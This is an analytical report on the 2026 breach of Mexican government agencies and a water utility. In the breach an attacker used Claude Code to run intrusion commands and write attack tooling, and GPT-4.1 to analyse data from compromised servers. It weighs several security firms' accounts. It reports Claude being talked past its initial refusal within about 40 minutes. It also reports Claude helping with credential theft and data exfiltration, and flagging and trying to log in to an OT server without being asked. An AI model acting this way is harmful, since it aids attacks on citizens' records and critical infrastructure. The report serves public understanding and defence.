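# How Claude Code and ChatGPT were used together in the 2026 Mexican government breach

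## What happened in the breach, and which AI systems were involved?

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into the computer networks of at least nine Mexican government bodies and copied very large numbers of tax, civil registry, vehicle, health and electoral records. Two commercial AI systems did much of the technical work. Claude Code, a programming assistant made by Anthropic, wrote commands and ran them on the victims' machines. GPT-4.1, a language model made by OpenAI, analysed data the attacker had copied from those machines. The case became public in February 2026, when Gambit Security, an Israeli cybersecurity start-up, announced that it had found the attacker's own records of the operation, including long conversations with Claude.

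Nobody has publicly named the attacker. Gambit Security's first post on the case, *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), attributed the breach to a small group of individuals. Gambit published a longer technical report in April, which the security firm SOCRadar summarized in *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026). That summary describes a single operator. Gambit's researchers did not believe a foreign government was behind the attack, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), an early version of Bloomberg's story. Whoever was responsible wrote to Claude in Spanish.

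### The course of the breach

Preparations began in November 2025. SOCRadar reports that the operator set up a project and drafted prompts (written instructions for an AI model) before touching any live system. The first major target, in late December, was the Servicio de Administración Tributaria (SAT), Mexico's federal tax authority. Claude Code at first refused to help, but about 40 minutes later it was running commands on a government server reachable from the public internet.

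The operator soon broke into other government bodies. The security company Trend Micro came across one of the operator's servers in a separate investigation. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* reports that conversations stored there showed break-ins at six Mexican government entities between 27 December and 4 January. Trend Micro later compared technical traces and concluded that it and Gambit had been watching the same attacker. If these six entities are among the nine Gambit reported, which seems likely, most of the victims were breached within nine days.

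Some of the targets may not have been planned. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Bloomberg that the operator was after every government identity within reach and asked Claude where else such identities might be stored. In January the operator got into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis of that intrusion by Dragos, a firm that specialises in industrial systems, describes an operator with no earlier interest in industrial targets.

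Besides copying files, the operator built two tools inside the tax authority's systems, according to SOCRadar. The first looked up taxpayers' details in several government databases in real time, and the second used such details to forge official tax certificates. This fits Gambit's guess that the operator wanted to create fraudulent identities, though in February Gambit's researchers still could not tell what, if anything, the operator had done with the government employees' identities.

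Accounts differ more on how long the breach lasted than on its dates. Late December to mid-February is about seven weeks. The first press reports gave about a month, and Gambit Security's first post said all nine institutions were affected within a month of the first break-in. That is compatible with the later dates if the operator spent the remaining weeks working inside networks that were already open. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gives two and a half months, which matches its dates of December 2025 to mid-February 2026 if all of December is counted.

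### The bodies affected and the records taken

The list below follows SOCRadar's summary of Gambit's technical report, and all the figures are Gambit's. "State of Mexico" means the state that borders the capital, not the country.

| Body | Level | What the operator took or broke into |
|---|---|---|
| Tax authority (SAT) | Federal | 195 million taxpayer records; 52 million directory records; login details |
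| National Electoral Institute (INE) | Federal | 13,800 voter card records |
| State of Mexico | State | 15.5 million vehicle records; 3.6 million property-owner records; millions of population registry entries |
| Jalisco | State | 50,000 patient records; 17,000 records of domestic violence victims |
| Michoacán | State | 2.28 million property records; 2,000 user accounts with readable passwords |
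| Tamaulipas | State | The system that manages user accounts; no records listed |
| Mexico City civil registry | City | About 220 million civil records; hundreds of judicial records; thousands of employees' login details |
| Mexico City health department | City | An email server; no records listed |
| Monterrey water utility | Municipal | 3,500 procurement records; 5,000 records of suppliers' bids |

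The tax authority and the Mexico City civil registry, which keeps records of births, marriages and deaths, account for the great majority of the total. Some smaller entries may still be more serious, since a list of domestic violence victims can do more harm than a much longer list of vehicles. The meaning of "compromised" also varies by row. For Tamaulipas and the Mexico City health department, the summary lists a break-in but no stolen records. For the electoral institute, it gives both the 13,800 records that the operator copied and Gambit's estimate that tens of millions were within reach. Jalisco counts as one body, but Gambit reports that the operator planted hidden malicious software across 20 of the state's agencies.

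Gambit put the total stolen at 150 gigabytes. Some of its findings are disputed. ThePrint's *Hacker uses Anthropic’s AI chatbot Claude to steal Mexican tax & voter* (2026), an updated version of the same story, reports that the tax authority and the electoral institute told Bloomberg they had found no sign of a breach, and that Jalisco's government denied one. The reported number of victims has also changed. Paganini (2026) counted ten agencies and a financial institution in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*.

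### How the case became public

Mexican officials said in December 2025 that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, but it is unclear whether they meant this one. The public account of the breach came from outside Mexico. Gambit's researchers were testing new ways to observe hackers online when they found material that the operator had left open to anyone who knew where to look. Dragos dates the recovery of the main collection to late February 2026.

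Gambit published its first post on 24 February, according to Live Science, and Bloomberg's story appeared the next day. Anthropic said it had investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. OpenAI said it had also banned the operator's accounts. Gambit withheld the technical details until 10 April so that the affected bodies could learn of the weaknesses first, a practice known as responsible disclosure.

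At Gambit's request, Dragos later examined the water utility intrusion and worked through more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Trend Micro also published what it had found on the exposed server. On 26 May, the research arm of the Israeli security company Check Point published *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), a survey of how criminals were using AI. The survey included the breach and called the pairing of the two models a "dual AI workflow".

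### A coding agent and a model behind an API

Claude Code and GPT-4.1 both rely on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce a fitting reply to whatever text they receive. Such a model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or log in to a server by itself. The software around the model determines what actions its output can lead to, and this software differed between the two systems.

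Claude Code is a coding agent, software that lets the Claude model run commands on a computer. Programmers ordinarily use it to write, test and repair programs. A person types a task, and the tool sends it to the model with relevant material such as the contents of files. The model replies with a command, which the tool runs. The tool then sends back the result, including any error messages, and the model uses it to propose the next command. This repeats until the task is finished or the person steps in. Trend Micro saw the same process in the conversations it recovered, where the tool passed the operator's prompts to Claude and ran attack commands based on its replies.

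One prompt can therefore set off many actions, and the agent can respond to a failed attempt without waiting for new instructions. Gambit counted 1,088 prompts from the operator and 5,317 commands executed by Claude Code, an average of just under five commands per prompt. The work took place over 34 sessions. A session is one continuous conversation, and the model starts each new session without the history of earlier ones unless it is given that history. The operator had the agent keep written notes on each victim so that it could read them later and resume unfinished work.

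GPT-4.1 was used differently, through an API (application programming interface), which lets software use a service directly instead of having a person type into a chat window. A program can send text to the model and get text back thousands of times with nobody watching. According to SOCRadar, the operator built a custom program that gathered technical information from compromised servers and sent it to GPT-4.1 for assessment. GPT-4.1 returned server reports, which were structured summaries of what the data showed about a machine. Gambit counted 2,597 such reports on 305 of the tax authority's internal servers. GPT-4.1 did not run any commands in this role.

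The contrast comes more from the surrounding software than from the models themselves. Claude Code also sends its requests to a model on Anthropic's computers, and a programmer could build an agent around GPT-4.1. The important difference in the breach was the job the operator gave each system.

Much of the press coverage calls the OpenAI side of the operation "ChatGPT". ChatGPT is the application in which people converse with OpenAI's models, while GPT-4.1 is a model that developers can also reach through the API. SOCRadar uses the name ChatGPT but specifies that it means the GPT-4.1 API, and Live Science uses both names in one article. The name "ChatGPT" suggests a person asking for advice in a chat window. Bloomberg's first story gives roughly that impression, saying that the hacker "turned to" ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or needed more information. But in the same story Simpson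 mentions thousands of detailed reports, which fits a program working through a long list of servers much better than a person typing questions.

### Where the two systems fitted into the intrusion

Break-ins of this kind tend to go through the same stages, whether a person or software does the work. The attacker first gets in, often through a known flaw in a machine that faces the internet. The attacker then looks around to find out which other machines are on the network, what runs on them and where passwords have been left exposed. Next, the attacker uses this information to try to gain wider access, either by acquiring more powerful rights on one machine or by moving to others. Finally, the attacker takes the data. The middle stages repeat because the attacker can look around again from each newly opened machine.

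At the Monterrey utility, the operator got into the office network and took procurement records. The operator also tried to get into a system linked to the utility's operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, but failed. Dragos found no evidence that the operator ever reached that equipment.

The operator used Claude Code for live work inside the victims' networks and GPT-4.1 to turn data from compromised servers into reports. Those reports then helped to set the tasks for new Claude Code sessions. With several hundred servers open at the tax authority, reading the data was a separate bottleneck from breaking in. Each server yields pages of technical detail, of which only a few lines may matter, so a person would have been slow to review it all.

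## What did Check Point report in May 2026, and where did its facts come from?

Check Point Research covered the Mexican breach in five paragraphs of its digest. It reported that a single operator attacked nine agencies with a "dual AI workflow", in which GPT-4.1's output went into the tasks for new Claude sessions. Check Point considered how the operator ran the campaign a more important lesson than the amount of data stolen.

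Check Point also used the breach to argue that AI-run attacks had moved from experiments by state-sponsored groups to use by criminals against real victims. It said that attackers went from planning with AI to using it in live attacks in March and April 2026, the two months the digest covers. But the Mexican attack was over by mid-February, and another of the digest's cases, a mass break-in platform called Bissa Scanner, had been running since September 2025. Researchers published detailed findings on both in April, which is probably why both are in the digest. Check Point's dates therefore reflect when the security industry learned of these attacks more than when criminals began them.

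### How the wording changed between versions

Check Point described the breach in a digest, a blog post and a weekly bulletin, all within about a week. The blog post, *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental*, introduces the digest to a wider readership, and the bulletin, by Check Point Research (2026), covers the breach in two sentences. The digest's page is dated 26 May, but the digest was probably available a few days earlier, because Check Point released the blog post on 22 May and the bulletin for 18 to 24 May already describes the digest as released.

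| | Digest | Blog post | Weekly bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uncovered the breach | Unnamed "researchers" | Gambit | Nobody named; a link to the blog post |
| What the AI did | Claude Code as an "interactive exploitation assistant" | AI as the "operational core of the attack" | "over 5,000 automated commands" |
| How the two models worked together | GPT-4.1's output went into tasks for new Claude sessions | Work "handled automatically, in a loop" | No description |
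| How far criminals had adopted such attacks | "in-the-wild criminal deployment" | "routine criminal deployment" | "routine criminal use" |

The small wording change in the last row greatly changes the claim. "In the wild" is security jargon for use against real victims, which one case is enough to establish. "Routine" means such use is frequent, but Check Point gives no count of AI-run attacks in any of the three versions.

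The more important difference here is over whether the models worked interactively with a person or ran in an automatic loop that needed nobody once it had started. Someone who read only the blog post, which describes the second AI system as "feeding instructions back into the first", could reasonably conclude that the operator had connected the two models and let them run on their own for weeks. GPT-4.1 would have picked each target, and Claude Code would have attacked it and sent back new data.

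People who had worked with the evidence or read Gambit's technical report instead described a human role in the operation. Gambit's Curtis Simpson told Bloomberg, in remarks relayed by Claims Journal, that "the human operator" learned from the reports what to attack next. SOCRadar wrote that the attacker could feed findings from one workflow into the other, and Live Science likewise reported that the hackers gave the reports back to Claude. *USMCA in the age of AI* (Miranda, 2026), an article on trade and cybersecurity, quotes Gambit's technical report as calling the breach "a hybrid, human-directed operation". Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million* (2026) gives the same impression, describing an attacker who combined manual techniques and automation.

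The blog post is partly right. Claude Code worked on its own in a loop between prompts, the program that sent server data to GPT-4.1 was automated, and the digest mentions steps that Claude took unprompted in some later sessions. But a person directed the operation, and the post applies the word "automatically" to all of it. The error may have come from condensing the digest's sentence about new Claude sessions. That sentence doesn't say who set the tasks, so a writer shortening it could leave out the operator without noticing.

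The digest's opening summary refers to AI models executing "autonomous attack workflows", which is hard to reconcile with the interactive assistant it describes a few paragraphs later. The blog post goes further and says commercial AI handled the exploitation work throughout the "entire operation", but Gambit itself estimated that Claude Code generated and ran about 75% of the remote commands, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

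The recovered logs contain more than a thousand prompts from the operator, so the stronger wording would mislead anyone using the case to judge how independent AI attackers had become by early 2026. It would make the breach seem to prove that two commercial models could run a campaign against a government unsupervised for weeks. Dragos warned against this kind of exaggeration in its own field, writing that some public discussion had amplified fear and hype about autonomous AI attacks on infrastructure, and that it had not seen attackers with that level of capability in industrial systems.

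### From the operator's files to the digest

Check Point's account of the Mexican case retells Gambit's findings. Check Point reports no forensic examination of its own in the case and credits researchers who had recovered material from servers the attacker controlled. Elsewhere in the same digest, it labels original work as its own, including data on how companies' staff use AI and research into security flaws in Claude Code.

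Gambit released those findings in stages. An editor's note in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1430* (2026) confirms that the first blog post appeared on 24 February. Bloomberg, however, said the research was published on Wednesday, which was 25 February. Gambit Security (2026) issued a press release that day announcing its public launch, $61 million in funding and the findings on Mexico. So 24 February is the better date for the first publication, although 25 February is when most people could have heard of it.

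The blog post blamed a small group of people, while the press release blamed "an individual actor". The press release is also inconsistent about the victims. It opens with nine government institutions but later lists ten government bodies and one financial institution. That list is very likely the source of the higher count Paganini gave on 1 March. If Dragos is right that Gambit recovered the main collection in late February, Gambit had only days to study it before publishing, which would explain the inconsistencies. The numbers may have changed as researchers read further.

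In March, Gambit told the trade publication Dark Reading that it suspected a group of probably fewer than five people, according to VPN Central. The technical report followed in April. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites it as *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*. By then, the account described one attacker, nine government organisations and a campaign that lasted until mid-February. The report also contained technical traces, such as file fingerprints and network addresses, that other security teams could check against their own records.

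News sites and security companies summarised the report within days. Check Point noticed it too, and its bulletin for 13 to 19 April (Check Point Research, 2026) linked to Hackread's article *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, which credits Gambit. The May digest matches the April version of events rather than the February one, with the same single operator, nine agencies, later end date, and counts of prompts, commands and sessions. Check Point must therefore have used the technical report or a close summary of it. The label for the two-model arrangement was not new either, since SOCRadar had written of a "dual-AI workflow" on 13 April.

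The May bulletin points to the blog post, which names Gambit, the company that holds the files. SOCRadar, Hackread and Check Point agree on the main facts because they all depend on Gambit, so their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence. By contrast, Dragos and Trend Micro both worked with original material, although Dragos did so at Gambit's invitation.

Copying can also preserve mistakes. Gambit Security's February post listed "295 civil records" among the stolen data, while SOCRadar's summary of the April report gives about 220 million for Mexico City's civil registry alone. The smaller number is almost certainly an error, perhaps a missing "million", but Live Science repeated it even after the technical report came out.

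### What Check Point added

Check Point makes three claims that go beyond Gambit's findings: that the attacker wanted money, that the breach resembled an earlier espionage campaign, and that others are copying the method.

Check Point calls the breach "financially motivated" but mentions no ransom demand, sale of data or payment. Gambit had seen no obvious financial motive, according to VPN Central's summary of the Dark Reading report. Check Point does not argue that the tool for forging tax certificates points towards fraud, though one could. It also didn't need the label to show that such attacks had spread beyond governments, because Gambit's judgement that no foreign state was behind this one was enough. The blog post generalises from the Mexican case, concluding that financially motivated criminals are using the capability "at scale, today".

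The comparison with espionage is better supported. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, in a campaign it labelled GTG-1002. Check Point points out that Anthropic published no technical traces for outsiders to check and that independent researchers disputed its account. In the Mexican case, researchers had recovered the attacker's own records. That is a fair point in favour of the Mexican evidence, and Trend Micro's later match with Gambit's attacker supports it. The claim that the two campaigns had a "similar architecture" is weaker. Both used a coding agent for live intrusion work, but Claude Code is the only shared component the digest names. It mentions no second model in the Chinese campaign, so the claim does not extend to the division of labour with GPT-4.1 that Check Point singles out.

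Check Point makes its strongest claim about copying in the blog post, where it says the Mexican attacker's method is "almost certainly being replicated elsewhere", but it names no attacker who copied it. In the digest, it argues instead that separate criminal groups arrived at similar uses of Claude Code independently, which would mean they were not copying. The examples are not especially close to the Mexican case either. The people behind Bissa Scanner used Claude Code to understand and repair their scanning software and to pick out valuable victims, which Check Point itself describes as one step back from the break-ins. EvilTokens, a phishing service also in the digest, divides work among several models, but they sort stolen email and write fraudulent messages. Neither example has one model carrying out a live intrusion while another analyses the servers.

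The broader claim about criminals looks sound in its modest form. The digest's own cases support it, as does Bloomberg's February story, which cited Amazon researchers who had found a small group using widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries. It is much harder to establish whether such attacks had become routine. Check Point acknowledges that every operation in the digest came to light because the attackers made mistakes or an AI company was monitoring its own service, so these cases can't show how common more careful attackers are.

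Each company also drew a lesson from the breach that suited its products. Gambit, which sells software for recovering from attacks, wrote that no amount of spending on prevention would have made this attack impossible. Check Point ended its blog post with a list of its security products and the principle that "prevention has to come first".

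## What did Claude Code do?

Claude Code did most of the technical work inside the victims' networks. Gambit estimated that it generated and ran about three quarters of the remote commands, and Dragos called Claude the "primary technical executor" of the intrusion it examined. An OpenAI spokesperson described the same split in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, saying that the attacker had run the campaign with "non-OpenAI models" and had used GPT-4.1 in parallel to analyse and summarise data from the compromised systems. OpenAI had an obvious reason to attribute the break-ins to a competitor's product. But it had also banned the operator's accounts, so it presumably had its own record of what the operator sent to GPT-4.1, which makes its statement stronger evidence than a retelling of Gambit's report.

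The operator hacked into several of the victims' systems manually, according to Gambit's findings as reported by Cybersecurity Dive (2026). If the operator used Claude against those victims, it was probably only after gaining access.

### The kinds of work

The most detailed public list of what Claude Code did comes from conversations that Trend Micro found on the operator's server. Trend Micro picked out 16 notable tasks, from scanning internal networks to copying databases out of them.

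Dragos lists intrusion planning among Claude's tasks. An attacker inside a large network has to keep deciding which machine to examine next and what to try when an approach fails. The operator's questions about where else to find government identities were also part of this planning.

Claude also mapped the networks and read the files it found on the machines, where administrators often leave internal addresses, usernames and even passwords. Trend Micro noted that people used to spend a long time reviewing such material by hand, and that an AI agent can do it almost immediately. Claude read what it needed for its own next step, while GPT-4.1 worked through data from hundreds of servers in bulk.

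Much of Claude's remaining work was writing attack programs. Gambit found more than 400 custom attack scripts, according to Live Science, and evidence that the attacker had exploited at least 20 specific security flaws, according to Claims Journal. These scripts are short programs for a single job, which Claude could write for a particular machine and then discard. Trend Micro also found well-known hacking tools that anyone can download, and Claude ran some of them.

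Finally, Claude ran commands on the victims' machines. It searched live databases for login details, tried to gain higher privileges, set up ways for the operator to get back in, and copied data out. This work most clearly separates the case from earlier ones in which criminals asked a chatbot for code and then used it themselves.

Claims Journal and Live Science both report that Claude refused or questioned some requests, at the start and later in the campaign, but that the operator still got its help.

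### Acting, reading the result and revising

When a command failed, Claude Code could do much of the work of finding out why and trying something else, because the tool sent the result of each command back to the model. An ordinary attack program does the same thing every time it runs, so if it fails, a person has to find out why and change it.

When a script fails, for example because it was written for a different version of a database, Claude reads the error message, which usually shows roughly what went wrong, then rewrites the relevant lines and runs the script again. If the script fails in a new way, Claude repeats the process with the new error. Much of the work of a break-in consists of small corrections like these, since an attacker rarely knows in advance how an organisation has set up its machines. Dragos considered this cycle one of its significant findings because it let the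 operator adapt quickly to an unfamiliar network.

The same cycle also ran over days, and its largest product was a program of about 17,000 lines, which Dragos says Claude wrote entirely by itself. The program had 49 modules, and Claude gave it a name ending in "APEX PREDATOR". Claude kept adding features and fixing whatever had failed throughout the intrusion. This is almost certainly the same program that the operator used to send data to GPT-4.1. Live Science gives that program's length as 17,550 lines. Dragos saw a similar pattern in a second program, which went from a basic version to one fit for regular use within two days.

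The program's length is weak evidence of its quality, because language models readily produce long code. Trend Micro judged that AI had probably helped write another of the operator's programs, partly because it had so many explanatory comments and handled errors so thoroughly. Dragos did not consider the toolset particularly sophisticated or novel, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. It matters more that Claude wrote the whole program and could keep changing it during the break-in.

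It is less clear how much of the correction came from Claude and how much from the operator. SecurityWeek writes that Claude refined the large program in response to the attacker's feedback. Dragos uses the broader phrase "operational feedback", which would also cover error messages and failed runs. Both kinds probably played a part. In the conversations Trend Micro recovered, the operator interrupted and redirected Claude when it went off course, so a person was watching at least some of the time.

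### The Monterrey water utility

The intrusion at the Monterrey water and drainage utility combined these kinds of work. Dragos published its report on the intrusion on 6 May 2026, based on more than 350 recovered files, mostly AI-written scripts. The files are good evidence of what Claude built, but the conversations between Claude and the operator are better evidence of who made each decision. Jay Deen, the Dragos analyst who wrote its post on the case, told Cybersecurity Dive that "the evidence presented by Gambit" showed how Claude had sped up the wider campaign, so Dragos was relying partly on Gambit for that point.

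Once inside the utility's office network, the operator gave Claude the broad task of gathering intelligence across it. Claude found a server that led towards the operational technology. The server ran software that passes information between industrial equipment and office systems, and it had a web page for monitoring and controlling that equipment. Utilities install such links so that staff can monitor a plant remotely, and attackers value them for much the same reason.

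Nobody had told Claude to look for industrial systems. According to SecurityWeek, it still recognised what the software was for, classed the server as a high-value target because of its connection to critical infrastructure, and recommended prioritising it. Dragos reports that Claude correctly identified the software within hours of gaining access to the office network. Claude then studied the login page, read the manufacturer's documentation and other public material, and made two rounds of automated attempts to get in.

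Every attempt failed, and the operator went back to copying data from other systems. Dragos saw no sign that the operator had reached the control systems or even seen how the plant was running. This is some evidence that the operator never got in, because a successful login would probably have left a trace in the notes Claude kept on each victim.

Because the login failed, it is also unclear how much danger the water supply was in. A successful login might have let the operator watch the equipment or interfere with it, depending on how the utility had set up the link. Claude tried to log in to one server by familiar means, and it is unknown whether the operator would have tried to take over anything behind it, so Cybersecurity Dive overstated the episode when it called it a "sophisticated takeover attempt".

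### What "independently identified" means

Dragos's central claim about the utility is that Claude "independently identified" the importance of the server. The download page for Dragos's *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* says, more strikingly, that the intrusion was set apart by "what the AI did without being asked". The evidence supports a narrower claim than that Claude decided on its own to attack a water system, which a reader could infer from that wording.

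Claude recognised an industrial system although the operator had given it no background on such systems and hadn't told it what to look for. It had to work out that the software on one of many servers related to pumps and drains outside the office network, and then see why an attacker might care. Claude's training had presumably included a lot of public writing about industrial software, and the operator benefited from that knowledge without knowing to ask for it.

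Reporting the server does not show that Claude had any aim of its own. The operator chose the utility, broke in and ordered the survey. Attackers survey a network to find machines worth attacking, and they normally look for the "crown jewels", security jargon for an organisation's most valuable assets. Claude applied a general instruction to a case the operator had not foreseen. A human assistant with the same instruction and some knowledge of water systems would very likely have reported the same server.

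It is harder to tell whether Claude decided by itself to try to enter the server after finding it. SecurityWeek says that Claude "recommended" both the target and the way in, which normally implies that someone could have refused. Dragos's post describes Claude researching the server and then carrying out the attempt, but doesn't say whether the operator approved it first. If the operator did, Claude acted much like an adviser who also does the work. Otherwise, it went from a request for information to an attack on critical infrastructure by itself, which would show much more initiative than ranking a server highly.

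Check Point Research mentions steps that Claude took unprompted on one of the civil registry's servers, but these were consistent with written guidance the operator had already given it. Here too, Claude was filling in the details of a job that the operator had defined.

Claims about what the operator knew have a similar problem. Dragos writes in its post that the attacker "did not demonstrate meaningful knowledge" of industrial systems, but on its download page it writes that the attacker "had no meaningful OT knowledge" (OT stands for operational technology). The recovered files can establish the first statement but hardly the second, because an expert who left the survey to Claude might have left the same record. The page also lists 11 government organisations besides the utility, while Gambit's April report lists nine victims in total, so the page may be less carefully worded. The post's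 wording is still the more plausible reading of the operator's behaviour, given that the rest of the campaign was about personal records.

In the Monterrey case, Claude found the link to the plant and tried the login page but got no further, so the case does not show whether it could have guided a novice through the industrial equipment itself. That is too little evidence to support the broader claim by Ari Ben Am, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank in Washington, who told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge". Dragos's view is that current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems.

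Dragos has good reason to worry about the recognition alone. It points out that many more attackers break into office networks than set out to attack industrial equipment. Most of them would probably not recognise a server like the one in Monterrey for what it was. If AI agents routinely point such servers out, some attackers who came for data will start trying to get into water or power systems. That would be true even if the agents never did more than a general instruction implied.

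### Known techniques at greater speed

Dragos was struck by how fast Claude put techniques to use, though it found nothing new in the techniques. Claude's tools were built from methods that security researchers had already published, many of which also appear in ordinary training material for penetration testers. Dragos estimated that Claude compressed days or weeks of programming into hours. The operator could also copy data from several systems at the same time. Deen said the speed had allowed "a wider expansion of activity" across the victims' office networks. Check Point Research similarly wrote that the speed and scale of the techniques in its digest's cases were new, though the techniques were not.

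This judgement seems right, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Dragos compared Claude's pace with its own informed estimate of how long such work usually takes, not with a measured attack done without AI. The gain also depends heavily on the attacker. A skilled team with its own tools ready would not have needed weeks to write new ones, so Claude might have saved it only a modest amount of time. Someone who could not have written the tools might never have done the work without Claude, so comparing hours with weeks understates the difference for them.

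An agent's speed helped the attackers only where there was a weakness to find. Across this campaign and a second one in Brazil, Trend Micro saw some attacks fail because the agent could find no workable route from one machine to the next. At the Monterrey utility, Claude found the server that mattered within hours but could not log in.

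## What did ChatGPT do, and how did its results get back to Claude?

At the tax authority, the operator had access to more servers than one person could easily study, and used GPT-4.1 mainly to work out what was on them. A 17,550-line program took technical information from 305 of the authority's internal servers and sent it to GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API. GPT-4.1 returned 2,597 reports, about 8.5 per server.

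The information was mostly about the machines. SOCRadar lists the programs running on each server, how administrators had set it up, and login details stored there. SOCRadar and Hackread, which both worked from Gambit's technical report, describe GPT-4.1 studying the computers on the network where taxpayer records were kept. Live Science instead writes that ChatGPT helped make sense of "the stolen documents", which could give the impression that it went through 195 million taxpayer records.

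### What the server reports contained

Hackread writes that the reports explained how the government had set up its servers and gave the hacker a structured map of them. According to SOCRadar, the analysis also picked out login details and useful services, and helped the hacker decide what to do first. In February, Gambit's Curtis Simpson made the stronger claim, quoted in Claims Journal, that the reports included "ready-to-execute plans" with the next internal targets and the credentials to use on them.

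If Simpson is right, GPT-4.1 contributed more than the word "analysis" suggests, because a plan replaces some of the operator's judgement, while a description of a server only saves reading time. But he was speaking for Gambit on the day of its public launch, and neither SOCRadar nor Hackread gives a figure for how often the recommendations were right. The reports may still have been useful even if many recommendations were wrong, since a bad one would often have led only to a failed attempt.

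Some early coverage wrongly credited these reports to Claude. Simpson had said only that "it" produced thousands of them. VentureBeat placed the quotation in a passage about Claude, while Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* inserted "[ChatGPT]" into it. Security Boulevard was almost certainly right, because Gambit's April report, as quoted by Hackread, counts 2,597 reports "generated by OpenAI".

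The number of reports is a poor guide to how much the operator learned. An average of 8.5 per server could mean that the program sent different kinds of data separately or returned to the same machines several times. Either way, many reports would have overlapped, so the number of servers, 305, is a better measure of how far the analysis reached. All of them belonged to the tax authority, only one of the nine victims. Dragos, which studied the water utility intrusion, also found that OpenAI's models were used for analysis but published no count of reports for the utility.

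### How the results got back to Claude

The published accounts imply roughly the following cycle. The operator gained access to a server, often with Claude Code's help. The program collected technical information from the server and sent it to GPT-4.1, which returned a report. The report helped set the task for a new Claude Code session. If that session gave access to another server, the cycle could repeat there.

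Software handled the collection and analysis. The accounts disagree about how the results got back to Claude, and Check Point's wording became stronger over time. Check Point Research's May digest did not specify who set Claude's new tasks, while the accompanying blog post described an automatic loop. In Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), the automated analysis "fed instructions back" into Claude sessions. A later Check Point post describes GPT-4.1 as "automatically tasking follow-on activity" and concludes that the human started the arrangement and the AI ran the operation.

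Both of these later Check Point publications cite Gambit's technical report for the breach, and neither presents new evidence about the hand-off. Simpson and Live Science say a person was involved in this step, and SOCRadar suggests the same with less certainty.

Gambit's figures also make a fully automatic hand-off less likely. If a program had turned each report into its own instruction for Claude, the logs should contain at least 2,597 prompts, but they contain only 1,088 for the whole campaign, not just the tax authority. There were only 34 sessions, or one for every 76 reports. Most of the reports must therefore have gone unused or reached Claude in batches. Software could have selected or combined them, but neither SOCRadar nor Hackread mentions any that did.

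Dragos also reports that the OpenAI models produced structured output in Spanish, the language the operator used with Claude. Claude can work in English or Spanish, so the choice of Spanish suggests that a person meant to read the output. This is weak evidence, because a model often answers in the language of its instructions regardless of who will read the answer.

The operator most likely carried the results from ChatGPT to Claude, but probably skimmed them or looked up particular servers instead of studying each one. Reading all 2,597 reports at five minutes each would have taken about 216 hours, or 31 hours a week for the seven weeks of the campaign.

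It is unclear how often a server report led to a new task for Claude. Gambit's widely quoted figures count what each system produced, but the number of Claude tasks that began with a server report would better measure how closely the two were used together. If there were only a few, GPT-4.1 was a useful reference for the operator but had little influence on the breach, whereas hundreds would mean it helped direct much of the work inside the tax authority.

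### Claude wrote the program that fed GPT-4.1

The program that sent data to GPT-4.1 was almost certainly the large one that Claude wrote and kept extending during the intrusion, because the two share a name and are nearly the same length. Hackread calls the tool that sent the data BACKUPOSINT.py, and Dragos reports that Claude named its script "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR". Both descriptions trace back to the files that Gambit recovered, though they may describe slightly different versions of the program.

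Hackread presents the program as the means of getting data to OpenAI, while Dragos calls it the operator's central framework for work after a break-in and does not list sending anything to GPT-4.1 among its functions. Most likely, the link to GPT-4.1 was one part of a much larger tool. If so, the program's length of 17,550 lines is a poor guide to how elaborate the analysis was, since sending text to a model and receiving a reply takes very little code.

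Claude therefore did the live intrusion work and also wrote the software that supplied ChatGPT with data. Dragos's statement that Claude wrote the script doesn't establish whose idea each part of it was, and the operator may have asked for the link to ChatGPT.

Claude also did some analysis, so its work overlapped with ChatGPT's. Trend Micro found that Claude read files and kept notes on each victim during the break-ins. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* lists operational reports among what the attackers got from Claude.

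There is much less evidence that GPT-4.1 took part in the break-ins, and none of the accounts describes it running commands on a victim's computer. Dragos does write that the two models "functioned as a coordinated capability" from the first survey of a network to the theft of data. This could suggest that GPT-4.1 was involved in the break-ins, but in the same passage Dragos gives OpenAI's models analytical roles and names Claude as the main executor.

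Trend Micro doesn't mention an OpenAI model. The break-ins it dates using the recovered conversations took place in the first nine days of the campaign, so the operator may have added GPT-4.1 later or run it from a server that Trend Micro didn't see. If the operator added it later, most of the victims had already been breached, and GPT-4.1 mainly helped the operator exploit existing access.

### Adviser or analyst?

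The published accounts differ on the role of OpenAI's model.

| Account | Role of OpenAI's model | How the operator used it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims Journal, 25 February | Adviser on moving through networks, login details and the risk of detection | Turned to it when Claude had problems or more information was needed |
| Paganini, 1 March | Analyst of stolen data | No details |
| SOCRadar, 13 April | Analyst of technical data from servers | Sent data in bulk through a custom program |
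| Dragos, 6 May | Analyst and writer of structured Spanish text | Gave it collected data to process |

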